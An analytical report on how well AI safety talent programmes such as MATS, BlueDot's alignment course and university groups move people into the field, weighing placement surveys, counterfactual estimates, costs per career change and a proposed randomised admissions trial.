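There is also no sign of a career follow-up from Stanford. The website menu on the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's page *Emma Beharry* lists featured projects from the summers of 2020 and 2021, but these show only what fellows wrote, although some of the fellows graduated years ago. A public account of what earlier fellows of XLab in Chicago went on to do is equally hard to find, and *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* explains how to apply for the 2026 fellowship. The same is true of CHERI, the Swiss programme that became Pivotal. Christopher Clay's LinkedIn data in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* includes ERA and Pivotal, but his preliminary figure of 80 per cent is for all nine fellowships together.

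*Assessing SERI/CHERI/CERI summer program impact by surveying fellows* surveyed the fellows of all three European and Californian programmes in 2022. It treated the three similar fellowships, which had somewhat different strategies, as a natural experiment, meaning that no researcher had assigned people to groups. The survey came too soon to show later careers, and the programmes had also chosen different kinds of people. CHERI's organisers explained in a comment that they had picked some fellows for being less familiar with existential risk, because they thought applicants who were already committed could probably get into something similar elsewhere.

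A policy like that can make a good programme look bad. For example, two fellowships might each admit 20 people. The first picks committed applicants, and 15 of them enter the field, though 13 would have done so anyway. The second picks newcomers, and eight enter, of whom three would have done so anyway. The first has the higher placement rate, 75 per cent against 40 per cent, but it changed two careers while the second changed five. A funder who saw only placement rates would support the less effective programme.

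### Which figures can be compared

| Programme | Date of count | Counted out of | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 alignment course | Early 2024 | 342 people offered a place | Roughly full-time on AI safety, from online profiles and a survey | 36% |
| MATS, first four cohorts | Early to mid 2024 | 72 replies from about 157 alumni | Job, internship or independent research in alignment or control | 78% (possible range 36–90%) |
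| MATS, spring 2024 extension | December 2024 | 18 replies from 36 fellows | Full-time on AI safety | 61% (possible range 31–81%) |
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Not stated | Work on AI safety or security | 80% |
| Kairos | 2026 | Not stated | Full-time role at a core organisation | about 80 people |
| ML4Good | Mid-2026 | About 400 alumni | Work "in the field", including places at MATS | about 38% |

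MATS's 78 per cent and the alignment course's 36 per cent are not directly comparable, because they treat missing people differently. BlueDot counts anyone it found no trace of as outside the field, while MATS leaves non-respondents out of the calculation. If MATS had counted them all as outside the field, its result would also have been 36 per cent. That would understate MATS's result, because BlueDot looked for people who didn't reply and MATS, in that survey, did not. Still, the true gap is probably smaller than the reported one. Some gap in MATS's favour is to be expected, since it offers selected researchers a full-time placement, while BlueDot gave three-quarters of its applicants a part-time course.

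The two MATS surveys are more comparable. The 61 per cent in the extension group covers only full-time work, and adding people who did some safety-related work brings it to 83 per cent. The earlier survey's 78 per cent had no minimum number of hours, so the comparable figure lies somewhere between those two. Independent researchers were also about equally common, at 29 and 33 per cent. The results are therefore consistent, but one survey had only 18 replies, so only a large difference would have shown up.

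ML4Good's 38 per cent and BlueDot's 36 per cent are similar only by coincidence. ML4Good's is a rounded figure that its founder gave in 2026 and includes trainees, while BlueDot's comes from a 2024 search for alumni working full-time.

### Why later counts are higher

The dates of the counts matter because the field has been growing. Suppose 100 people who want to work in AI safety take a course that has no effect on their careers. If employers have room for 30 of them in 2024 and 60 in 2026, the placement rate doubles between the two counts. The organisers may conclude that the course helped, even though the increase came entirely from 30 jobs that someone else created.

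Following every cohort for the same length of time corrects for older cohorts having had longer to find work, but not for the growth of the field. People who finished in 2024 and looked for work in 2026 had a larger field to join than people who finished in 2022 and looked in 2024. Comparing the number of alumni in the field with the field's size helps more. If a programme's alumni in AI safety rise from 30 to 60 while the field doubles, their share of the field has stayed the same.

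A placement rate can also fall because the field is growing. If the number of beginners rises faster than the number of junior posts, a smaller share of them will find work, even if their course has improved. SPAR's applications more than doubled in six months, and few senior people are available to supervise newcomers. More foundation money for individual grants can raise the rate, because it lets more alumni call themselves independent researchers, a category that made up over a third of MATS's 78 per cent.

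BlueDot expects its current courses to have a greater impact, partly because graduates now have far more opportunities than in 2022. More opportunities will raise the number of graduates in the field, but they are also open to people who never took the course. If it has become easier to enter AI safety without the course, the course may be responsible for a smaller share of the graduates working in the field.

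Some of the growth does come from the programmes. About a tenth of MATS's alumni from before 2025 had co-founded a start-up in the field, and Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. When Apollo hires someone from another fellowship, that person counts in the other fellowship's placement figures but not in MATS's.

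## What people already in the field say brought them there

In 2020 and again in 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had led them in that direction. Follow-up studies instead start with people who took a course and check whether they entered the field. Respondents gave student groups a lot of credit in both surveys. The foundation funds many of those groups, and it ran the surveys partly to decide what to fund next.

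### Whom the foundation asked

Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 survey, calls it "primarily data about success stories" in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and other fields recommended people whose careers they thought especially valuable, and the foundation's staff chose whom to survey from those suggestions. The rough test Rose gave advisers was whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being barred from the field.

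Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90 per cent) replied, even though Rose thinks the questions took around three hours. (Each respondent got $200 for themselves or a charity.) Non-response is therefore a much smaller problem than in MATS's alumni survey. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem than non-response. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that respondents were asked about, and leaders of several of those organisations, including 80,000 Hours, commented on the survey's design. At least six respondents worked at Open Philanthropy or had close ties to it. According to Rose, 61 per cent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

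The foundation wanted people who had become promising since mid-2017, but advisers tend to know people who have been involved for a while. The average respondent first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018.

The foundation's 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including employees of frontier AI companies, staff of research, policy and field-building organisations, and people early in their careers. The foundation found them ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. People these organisations put forward are more likely than most to have benefited from one.

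### Four influences each

In answer to the central, open-ended question in 2020, respondents thought back to when they were teenagers and listed whatever had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. They then picked the four most important items. Rose asked them to look beyond EA and told them not to worry, while listing, about whether something else would have had the same effect, which the survey covered separately. A top-four influence is therefore something a respondent credited, though she may have been able to do without it.

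The 217 people gave 867 answers, slightly more than half of which had no clear connection with EA or related communities. The influences they named included supportive families and a naturally open mind, as well as organisers of student groups.

In 2023 the leading answers, and some of the much less common ones, were:

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
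| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online alignment course now run by BlueDot | 5 | 2% |

Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one organisation or programme that the foundation's field-building team was funding. 80,000 Hours, which is second in the table, cites the survey as evidence that field-building works.

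Most of the 82 respondents were probably thinking of EA groups, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022 and the AI safety groups at Harvard and Stanford didn't start until 2022. The 25 per cent figure is good evidence that EA groups mattered to people in the field, but much weaker evidence about the AI safety clubs that Kairos now pays for.

The low counts for MATS and the alignment course don't show that they were ineffective, because both were new. Rose estimates that two to four years often pass between someone's first contact with EA ideas and the point where advisers would recommend them, and MATS began only in autumn 2021. A survey like this can also miss much of a course's effect. Only five people named the online version of the alignment course, but BlueDot had found 123 people from its 2022 intake working in the field by early 2024. Some of them will have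 arrived after the survey, and others may have ranked something else higher. A student who took the same course through her university's group would probably have named the group.

The two surveys are hard to compare, partly because Open Philanthropy published the 2020 results as shares of all answers, not of people. Local and student EA groups together came first that year, or tied with 80,000 Hours, on the open question, but it is unclear whether they had become more important by 2023. Conferences probably had. In 2020, fewer than 8 per cent of respondents named the Centre for Effective Altruism, which organises them and ranked third, while in 2023, 12 per cent named the conferences alone. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ranked fifth in 2020, but only 3 per cent named it in 2023. Different people answered each time, so some of these changes may reflect whom Open Philanthropy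 asked.

### The same people, given a list

Later in the 2020 survey, respondents rated how much each of 34 listed organisations, writers, groups and websites had helped or hindered them, and picked the three that had helped most. Groups fell from first or joint first on the open questions to fourth on one of these measures and seventh on the other. Open Philanthropy itself rose from 13th or 15th to first or second.

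The survey wasn't anonymous, and some respondents must have hoped for a grant one day, so flattery is an obvious explanation for that rise. Rose offers another explanation, that people may have been crediting the foundation for things it had paid for, and recommends mostly ignoring the foundation's rank. People may also answer an easier question than the one on the form, such as whether they like an organisation. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by leaving an organisation, writer or group out of their top four, then choosing it from the list over one they had included.

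The open question seems the better guide, since respondents answered it without seeing a list of options. But a list can remind people of something important they had forgotten. Rose suggests giving the different measures equal weight.

No single effort dominated, however Rose measured importance. On the ratings, the best efforts scored about 40 times as much as the worst, and none got more than a tenth of the total. The team had thought it plausible that a few would turn out more than 100 times as important as the rest. Conversations and other direct contact with particular people received about 30 per cent of the credit when Rose compared the named people, organisations, writings and groups among the top-four answers.

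*EA Survey 2022*, which was open to the whole EA movement, had similar results. Of its respondents, 22.6 per cent had first heard of EA from someone they knew, 13.5 per cent from 80,000 Hours, and 13.1 per cent from a book, article or blog post. Local and university groups had become a more common starting point. Respondents also chose from a list up to three things that had most helped them to do good in the previous 12 months. About 41 per cent chose personal contact, 31 per cent 80,000 Hours and 20 per cent a local group. But most people in the survey don't work on AI, and many local groups aren't for students, so it is only a loose check on the foundation's results.

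### Four universities

Rose also used the ratings in the 2020 survey to compare groups, giving a group 10 points for each "helped me a lot", 3 for "helped" and 1 for "slightly helped", and subtracting the same numbers for hindrance. University groups received 64 per cent of the points for all EA groups. Four universities, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received 44 per cent.

Rose also weighted respondents by how much the foundation and its advisers expected from their careers, which raised the four universities' share to 53 per cent. This weighting can produce odd results. For example, OpenAI did much better in the weighted rankings because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased the good they would do.

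This result has possible explanations other than groups at famous universities being the best investment for donors. The groups at these four universities were older than many others, so they had more time to influence people. The advisers may also have known more graduates of famous universities. Stanford's group was small and struggling before 2019. It may still have made a great difference to a handful of people, or Stanford may just have had many students whom the foundation would later rate highly, some of whom went to a few meetings.

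Many respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that organising had drawn them into the field. This is a benefit of having a group that most members don't get.

### The members nobody asked

In the foundation's 2023 survey, 82 people named a university group when asked what brought them into the field. The survey can't show what share of group members entered the field, because the foundation didn't invite members who went into other careers. The 82 could have come from 410 members, which would be a very high rate of one in five, or from 41,000, which would be one in 500.

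The first number is certainly too low, because more than 80 universities had EA groups in 2022 and 410 members would mean about five in each. The second would mean about 500 in each, which is possible if it counts everyone who ever attended. The true rate lies somewhere in that wide range and depends heavily on who counts as a member. The 82 include only people the foundation reached, so the groups' full contribution was larger.

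Even a count of members wouldn't show whether groups lead people into the field. In 2020, 155 of the 217 respondents (71 per cent) had had some contact with a local group, but to judge the effect of that contact, one would need to know how common it was among equally interested people who did something else. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 students who care about existential risk enter the field, 142 of them (71 per cent) after contact with a group. If 568 of the other 800 (also 71 per cent) had contact, a fifth of the students enter the field whether or not they met a group. If only 240 of the 800 had contact, 37 per cent of the students who met a group enter the field, compared with 9 per cent of those who didn't.

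A survey of the 200 who entered the field can't distinguish these two cases. Medical researchers have the same problem when they ask patients what they ate, so they also ask healthy people the same questions. Even then, part of the gap between 37 and 9 per cent could be a selection effect.

People who had a bad experience are missing as well. Few respondents in 2020 said that any item on the questionnaire's list had hindered them, but the foundation is unlikely to have surveyed someone whom a pushy organiser had driven away from the subject.

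### Looking back from a good job

Respondents were describing events from several years earlier, and they knew what those events had led to. Rose thinks it plausible that people overestimate how much particular events mattered in their lives, especially the less obvious ones. A talk that led to a job is easier to remember than equally interesting talks that didn't.

Respondents may also have remembered their younger selves as more sympathetic to these ideas than they were. On average, they had first heard of EA or related ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been best. Three said they should have heard at birth. Rose acknowledges that some may have wanted to seem like they would always have agreed, but still took the answers as support for outreach to high schools. Only five people wished they had heard later, as one would expect in a group of people who liked what they heard and stayed.

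### One career, several claims

In 2026, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker collected nine career stories that give the detail missing from an answer such as "university group". Most are summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude, with comments from the subjects, and two of the nine people work for Coefficient Giving.

Adam Kaufman thought from an early age that AI far more capable than people would be frightening, but he didn't expect to live to see it. At Harvard he joined the AI safety group's introductory reading group and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat he talked in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, spent his fellowship at Redwood, took time off from university and has worked at Redwood since. He thinks he probably wouldn't have got his current job without the hot-tub conversation, and that the chance to intern at Redwood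 was necessary. He also calls the Harvard group "probably fairly counterfactual".

If Adam Kaufman is right that the club, the retreat and MATS were each necessary, removing any one of them would have meant one fewer researcher at Redwood. Each program can then be credited with his career, but adding up those credits counts him three times. How a funder should count him depends on its decision. If it is considering whether to close MATS while the club and the retreats continue, it should give MATS full credit for him. If it is considering whether to pay for all three, it should count one researcher for the combined cost.

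Adding up the separate effects of several influences can also understate their combined effect. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, met these ideas at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, went to a summer camp at 17 or 18, and made friends in Cambridge's EA group. He still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to stop waiting until he was certain, and put him in touch with researchers, some of whom he already knew but hadn't approached. After university he nearly accepted a trading firm's offer, but did three AI safety internships instead. If a friend from the group would have given him the same push a few months later without the call, and the call would have been enough without the friend, then removing either one would have changed little. Each would seem to have had almost no effect on its own, even though he might be a trader now if he had had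 neither.

Other influences mainly get people interested sooner. Catherine Brewer guesses that she took AI safety seriously about six months earlier because people around her in Oxford were already thinking about it. Being around them also led her to the Cambridge summer fellowship, so those six months may have made more difference than they seem to.

Rose split shared credit when counting the 2020 answers. If someone named coaching from 80,000 Hours, for instance, half the credit went to the organisation and half to the coach. This keeps the total from exceeding the number of answers, but the halves don't measure how much either influenced the person. The 2023 percentages count people, and each person could name four things, so the 25 per cent who named a university group may overlap with the 20 per cent who named 80,000 Hours. Together they could make up anywhere from 25 to 45 per cent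 of respondents.

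## Comparisons with people who did not take part, and cost per career change

BlueDot, MATS and Kairos have each tried to work out what their participants would have done without them. None had a comparison group, so they relied on application forms and on what participants said about themselves.

### Estimates without a comparison group

BlueDot credited the 2022 alignment course with 20 of its 105 new entrants because those 20 had planned a different career or had no plans when they applied. The other 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to get there. BlueDot concluded only that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, but it counted all 20 in its closing summary.

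This estimate could be too high. ChatGPT came out ten months after these people described their plans, and some of them might have changed direction in 2023 without any course. They had also just applied to spend weeks studying alignment, so they were probably more interested than their career plans suggested. But the estimate could be too low, because it assumes that all 85 of the others would have carried out their tentative plans. If a quarter of them would have given up those plans without the course, the course would be responsible for another 21 careers, doubling the total.

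At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its scholars to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". About 24 per cent said they would have done alignment research on their own, and 13 per cent said they would have done it with a mentor. So up to 37 per cent expected to do alignment research anyway, or somewhat fewer if some people gave both answers. Another programme, the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, which is similar to MATS, was one scholar's alternative. Of the rest, 21 per cent would have worked at a technology company on something else, and 13 per cent would have taken classes.

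The scholars answered before they had made friends or written papers at MATS, so gratitude probably affected them less than it affects alumni. But the question covered only one winter. Someone who would have stayed at a software company until March might still have joined a safety organisation in June, and someone doing research alone might have run out of money and left the field. People also don't always know what they would have done. One scholar thought they would have taken a job at an AI lab, then added that this "may not have been realistic". Alumni have the same difficulty, and the unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey warns that their views of the programme's effect are not a controlled estimate.

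Kairos gives its before-and-after surveys as one reason for crediting itself with many of its roughly 80 placements, but its announcement includes no results from them. Suppose SPAR participants estimate their chances of working in AI safety in such a survey, and the average rises from 40 to 60 per cent in three months. Other events in those months could have contributed to the rise, such as the release of Claude Mythos or the Hugging Face incident in 2026. The average will also rise if people who lose interest drop out before the second survey. The survey could also understate the programme's effect, because students may apply when they are unusually enthusiastic. If their enthusiasm would otherwise have faded, a programme that kept it steady did some good, but the survey would show no change.

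### What each career change cost

BlueDot put the cost of the 2022 course at £440 per student. For the 342 people it offered places, that comes to £150,480. The cost per career change depends almost entirely on whose career changes one credits to the course.

| Careers credited to the course | Number | Cost per career |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the field | 105 | about £1,400 |
| The 20 who had no plans to enter it, and a quarter of the other 85 | 41 | about £3,700 |
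| All of the 20 | 20 | about £7,500 |
| A bare majority of the 20 | 11 | about £13,700 |

Even the highest of these figures is low for a new professional, since foundations in this field pay much more for a summer placement. But the £440 per student covers only the organisers' spending, not the students' time. If each of the 342 students put in 30 hours and valued an hour at £15, their time was worth £153,900, slightly more than the course cost to run. This is a rough upper figure, because some students put in much less time and many enjoyed the reading.

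The £7,500 also leaves out the cost of anything that came between the course and the job. For someone who needed both the course and MATS, the full cost of the career change includes MATS too.

In other ways, the calculation understates the course's effect. It gives no value to the 85 people who, according to BlueDot, would have entered the field anyway but did so sooner because of the course. If they entered six months sooner on average, and the other 20 people stay for three years, the course would have added about 42 years of work from the first group and 60 from the second, at a cost of roughly £1,500 per year of work. Nobody has measured either length of time, but speeding people up could easily account for a large part of what the course achieved.

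Research fellowships cost far more per person. Chicago's XLab received $380,800 in grants in 2025, when it advertised 10 to 20 places. If all the money went to the summer programme, each place cost between $19,000 and $38,000. If the fellowship raised each fellow's chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, each extra career in the field cost $95,000 to $190,000. If the effect was 5 points, the cost was four times as high. Funders therefore need a good estimate of the effect much more for a research fellowship than for a cheap course.

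Fellowships also use mentors' time, which budgets don't show. When MATS surveyed its mentors in 2023–24, 95 per cent said that an additional scholar would take time away from their own projects. The typical scholar communicated with their mentor for two hours a week. A fellowship that adds a junior researcher may therefore delay the work of a senior one, although mentors also reported getting useful help from their scholars.

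In a survey, MATS alumni said that on average they would have come for $2,160 a month, and 35 per cent said they would have come for nothing. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it take about 18 more scholars. It acknowledged that the survey couldn't reach anyone who had stayed away because the original stipend was too low.

### Two trials and a near miss

No fellowship on AI safety or existential risk seems to have published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. The main source for this is *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, which reviewed 17 programmes but left out GovAI, Pivotal and the university programmes at Stanford and Chicago. The closest evidence comes from two organisations with ties to effective altruism, one concerned with animals and the other with teenagers.

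Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work in animal protection, ran two randomised trials with people who applied to it in 2020. One tested a nine-week online course on animal advocacy, effective altruism and career planning, so it was quite similar to an introductory fellowship. The other tested a careers call of about an hour. The charity registered its plans in advance, invited a random half of the applicants to each service, and apologised to the other half for not being able to offer them a place.

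It invited 161 of 321 applicants to the course, and 42 of those invited finished everything. It invited 68 of 134 applicants to a call, and 62 of those invited had one. Six months after they applied, it surveyed all the applicants about their attitudes, career plans, recent career steps and how much good they expected to do.

People invited to the course reported more changes to their career plans than the control group. The difference was equivalent to about two more people in ten making a small change to their long-term plans. People invited to a call reported more career steps, and about one more person in ten had found a new role they thought would help animals. Neither service changed people's attitudes, such as which causes they thought most important.

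The charity called this tentative evidence that both services worked. But more people in the control groups than in the invited groups did not answer the later survey. Randomisation had made the groups alike at the start, but the people who replied might not be alike. Those who had received the apology may have answered only if they were especially keen, which would hide some of the effect, or those who had enjoyed a call may have answered because they had good news, which would exaggerate it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant.

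The charity also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn between seven and thirteen months after they applied, which avoids the problem of missing replies. It found the results promising but acknowledged that its ratings were subjective and the period was short. One adviser to the studies doubted that the trials could establish any effect, but thought the LinkedIn checks were the part most worth continuing, preferably with an outside rater who did not know which group each person was in.

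The trials' results are consistent with a useful effect on careers and with no effect. They do show that a small organisation can randomise applicants to a careers programme. Afterwards the charity went back to judging its effect through interviews. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) estimated that its course had produced five adjusted placements, each worth roughly as much as adding a new top candidate to the field who then takes an average job at an animal charity. Unlike a simple count of placements, this unit allows for the person who would otherwise have got the job, but the estimate still depends on what people say they would have done without the course.

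Leaf, which runs programmes for exceptional British teenagers, had 755 applicants for its 2023 residential fellowship on doing good. According to Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, the director and a researcher compared accepted applicants with those who had narrowly missed a place, three months later, and adjusted statistically for differences between the two groups. The results were "disappointing", with some evidence of positive changes but less than the director had hoped for given the expense. He guessed that the fellowship was about a third as cost-effective as the previous year's and stopped giving priority to residential programmes.

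Leaf has not published the size of the effects, so readers can't tell whether it found a small benefit or almost none. Three months is also too short to learn about the careers of people who are mostly 16 or 17. Still, this is a rare case of an organiser changing its plans because of a comparison.

He then moved to online fellowships, which cost about £250 for each participant who reached the highest level of engagement. He judged them partly by application numbers and by participants' own reports, and most participants said their career plans had changed. But participants' reports had made the residential fellowship look fine too, and an earlier online course had changed plans about as often. The online programmes may well be better value, since they are so much cheaper, but Leaf has not reported comparing their participants with rejected applicants.

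### Evidence from other fields

The best comparison for policy fellowships comes from American government. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* used data on more than 2,000 applicants to four fellowships that bring people into public service, and compared fellows with finalists who had similar motivation. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship, and were still significantly more likely to hold one up to eight years after starting it.

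Selectors had still preferred the fellows to the finalists, so part of the 30 points may be a selection effect. Even so, the result makes it plausible that a fellowship can affect where people work for years afterwards. If MATS had an effect of 30 percentage points and 75 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety, then 45 per cent of all its alumni would have worked in the field anyway.

The effect in AI safety could be smaller, since a rejected finalist can apply to several similar fellowships or do independent research on a grant. It could also be larger, because employers in the field rely heavily on references from people they know. GovAI and Horizon resemble the American fellowships more than student reading groups do, and I would not apply the figure to reading groups.

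The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren made an even closer comparison, between applicants just above and just below the score cutoff for US National Institutes of Health grants to researchers who had recently finished a doctorate. These applicants are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in later careers at the cutoff probably comes from the grant. Using applications from 1980 to 2000, Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20 per cent.

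Those applicants had already chosen research, and many who missed a grant found other support. MATS's more experienced fellows are in a similar position, so the program may have only a modest effect on their output. A second-year undergraduate has made fewer career decisions, so a fellowship might change her career more, although ten weeks is much less time than a postdoctoral grant provides.

Other student programmes often have no better evidence than AI safety fellowships have. Donohue, Laforest and colleagues (2026), in *USEQIP*, surveyed 198 alumni of a two-week summer school in quantum computing at the University of Waterloo in Canada and got 36 replies. Of these, 25 (69 per cent) said that the school had influenced their career a great deal. Because the other 162 did not reply, the share among all 198 could be anywhere from 13 to 94 per cent.

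Donohue and colleagues also searched public profiles and found information on 320 of 387 alumni. Among those who had finished their first degree, 75 per cent had gone on to graduate study related to quantum science. But the school received 1,741 applications between 2019 and 2025 and invited only 205 people, and it selects partly for enthusiasm about quantum research, so many alumni would probably have gone on to such study anyway. Searching for some of the roughly 1,500 unsuccessful applicants in the same way would have provided a comparison.

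### A trial that a fellowship could run

A fellowship with more good applicants than places could fill some places by lottery. According to the unsigned count, MATS mentors ranked 189 people for summer 2026, and MATS made 126 offers. It could have made 63 offers to the mentors' clear favourites and drawn the other 63 at random from the remaining 126. Because each mentor needs particular skills, a mentor would name two acceptable people for a place, and one of them would be chosen at random.

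Two years later, someone who didn't know the result of the draw would look up all 126 and record who worked full-time in AI safety. Paying people to answer a short survey would help fill the gaps. The organisers should define "AI safety" before the draw, so that nobody can adjust the definition to suit the study's results.

The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

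where p is the share who would enter the field without the fellowship and q is the share who enter with it. The 7.84 follows from two conventions, a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is.

| Example | Without | With | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research fellowship, large effect | 40% | 60% | about 95 |
| Research fellowship, moderate effect | 40% | 50% | about 385 |
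| Student group's introductory course | 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| Course with the effect BlueDot estimated for 2022 | 30% | 36% | about 960 |

Two MATS rounds would provide 126 people in each group, enough to detect the large effect but not the moderate one. The 2022 alignment course was far too small for a trial to confirm BlueDot's estimate, even if the estimate was right. SPAR could run a larger trial, since it had 6,000 applications for well over 500 places. If it drew 500 participants from 1,000 suitable applicants, one round could be enough to detect a rise from 10 to 16 per cent.

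Some people who lose the draw will get into another fellowship, or into the same one next time. The researchers must keep them in the control group, because removing them would exclude many of the most determined people. If one in five of the control group gets into a fellowship and benefits just as much, a true effect of 20 points will appear as 16, and the trial will need about 150 people in each group, or three MATS rounds. The 16-point figure is more useful to a funder deciding whether to close one fellowship while the others continue.

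A random draw also risks rejecting the best applicants when mentors could have identified them. MATS has argued that most of its impact comes from a few exceptional people, and it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Guaranteeing places to the mentors' top choices largely meets this objection, but the trial then measures the effect only on applicants near the margin of admission. The trial would also count a future founder of an organisation as one career, and it would show a benefit even if fellows only took jobs that people in the control group would otherwise have got.

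An organiser who won't admit people by lottery could compare the last people admitted with the first people turned away. This has become easier at MATS, where each stream reviewed its own applications until a central review was introduced in summer 2026, according to the unsigned *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. But comparing 63 people in each group would reliably detect only an effect of about 24 points. The two groups may also differ in ways that are hard to guess. At the London School of Economics, for instance, application scores moderately predicted how engaged fellows became, but high marks for writing went with less engagement (*LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted*).

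A draw held in summer 2027 would not give a two-year result until 2029, and by then the fellowship and the job market would have changed. Studying past applicants could provide weaker evidence much sooner. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 429 applicants and too little money to admit everyone its mentors wanted. It described the people who narrowly missed a place as "generally quite talented". They have now had more than two years to find work, and a search like the one Kairos ran for its own alumni could show how many work in AI safety.
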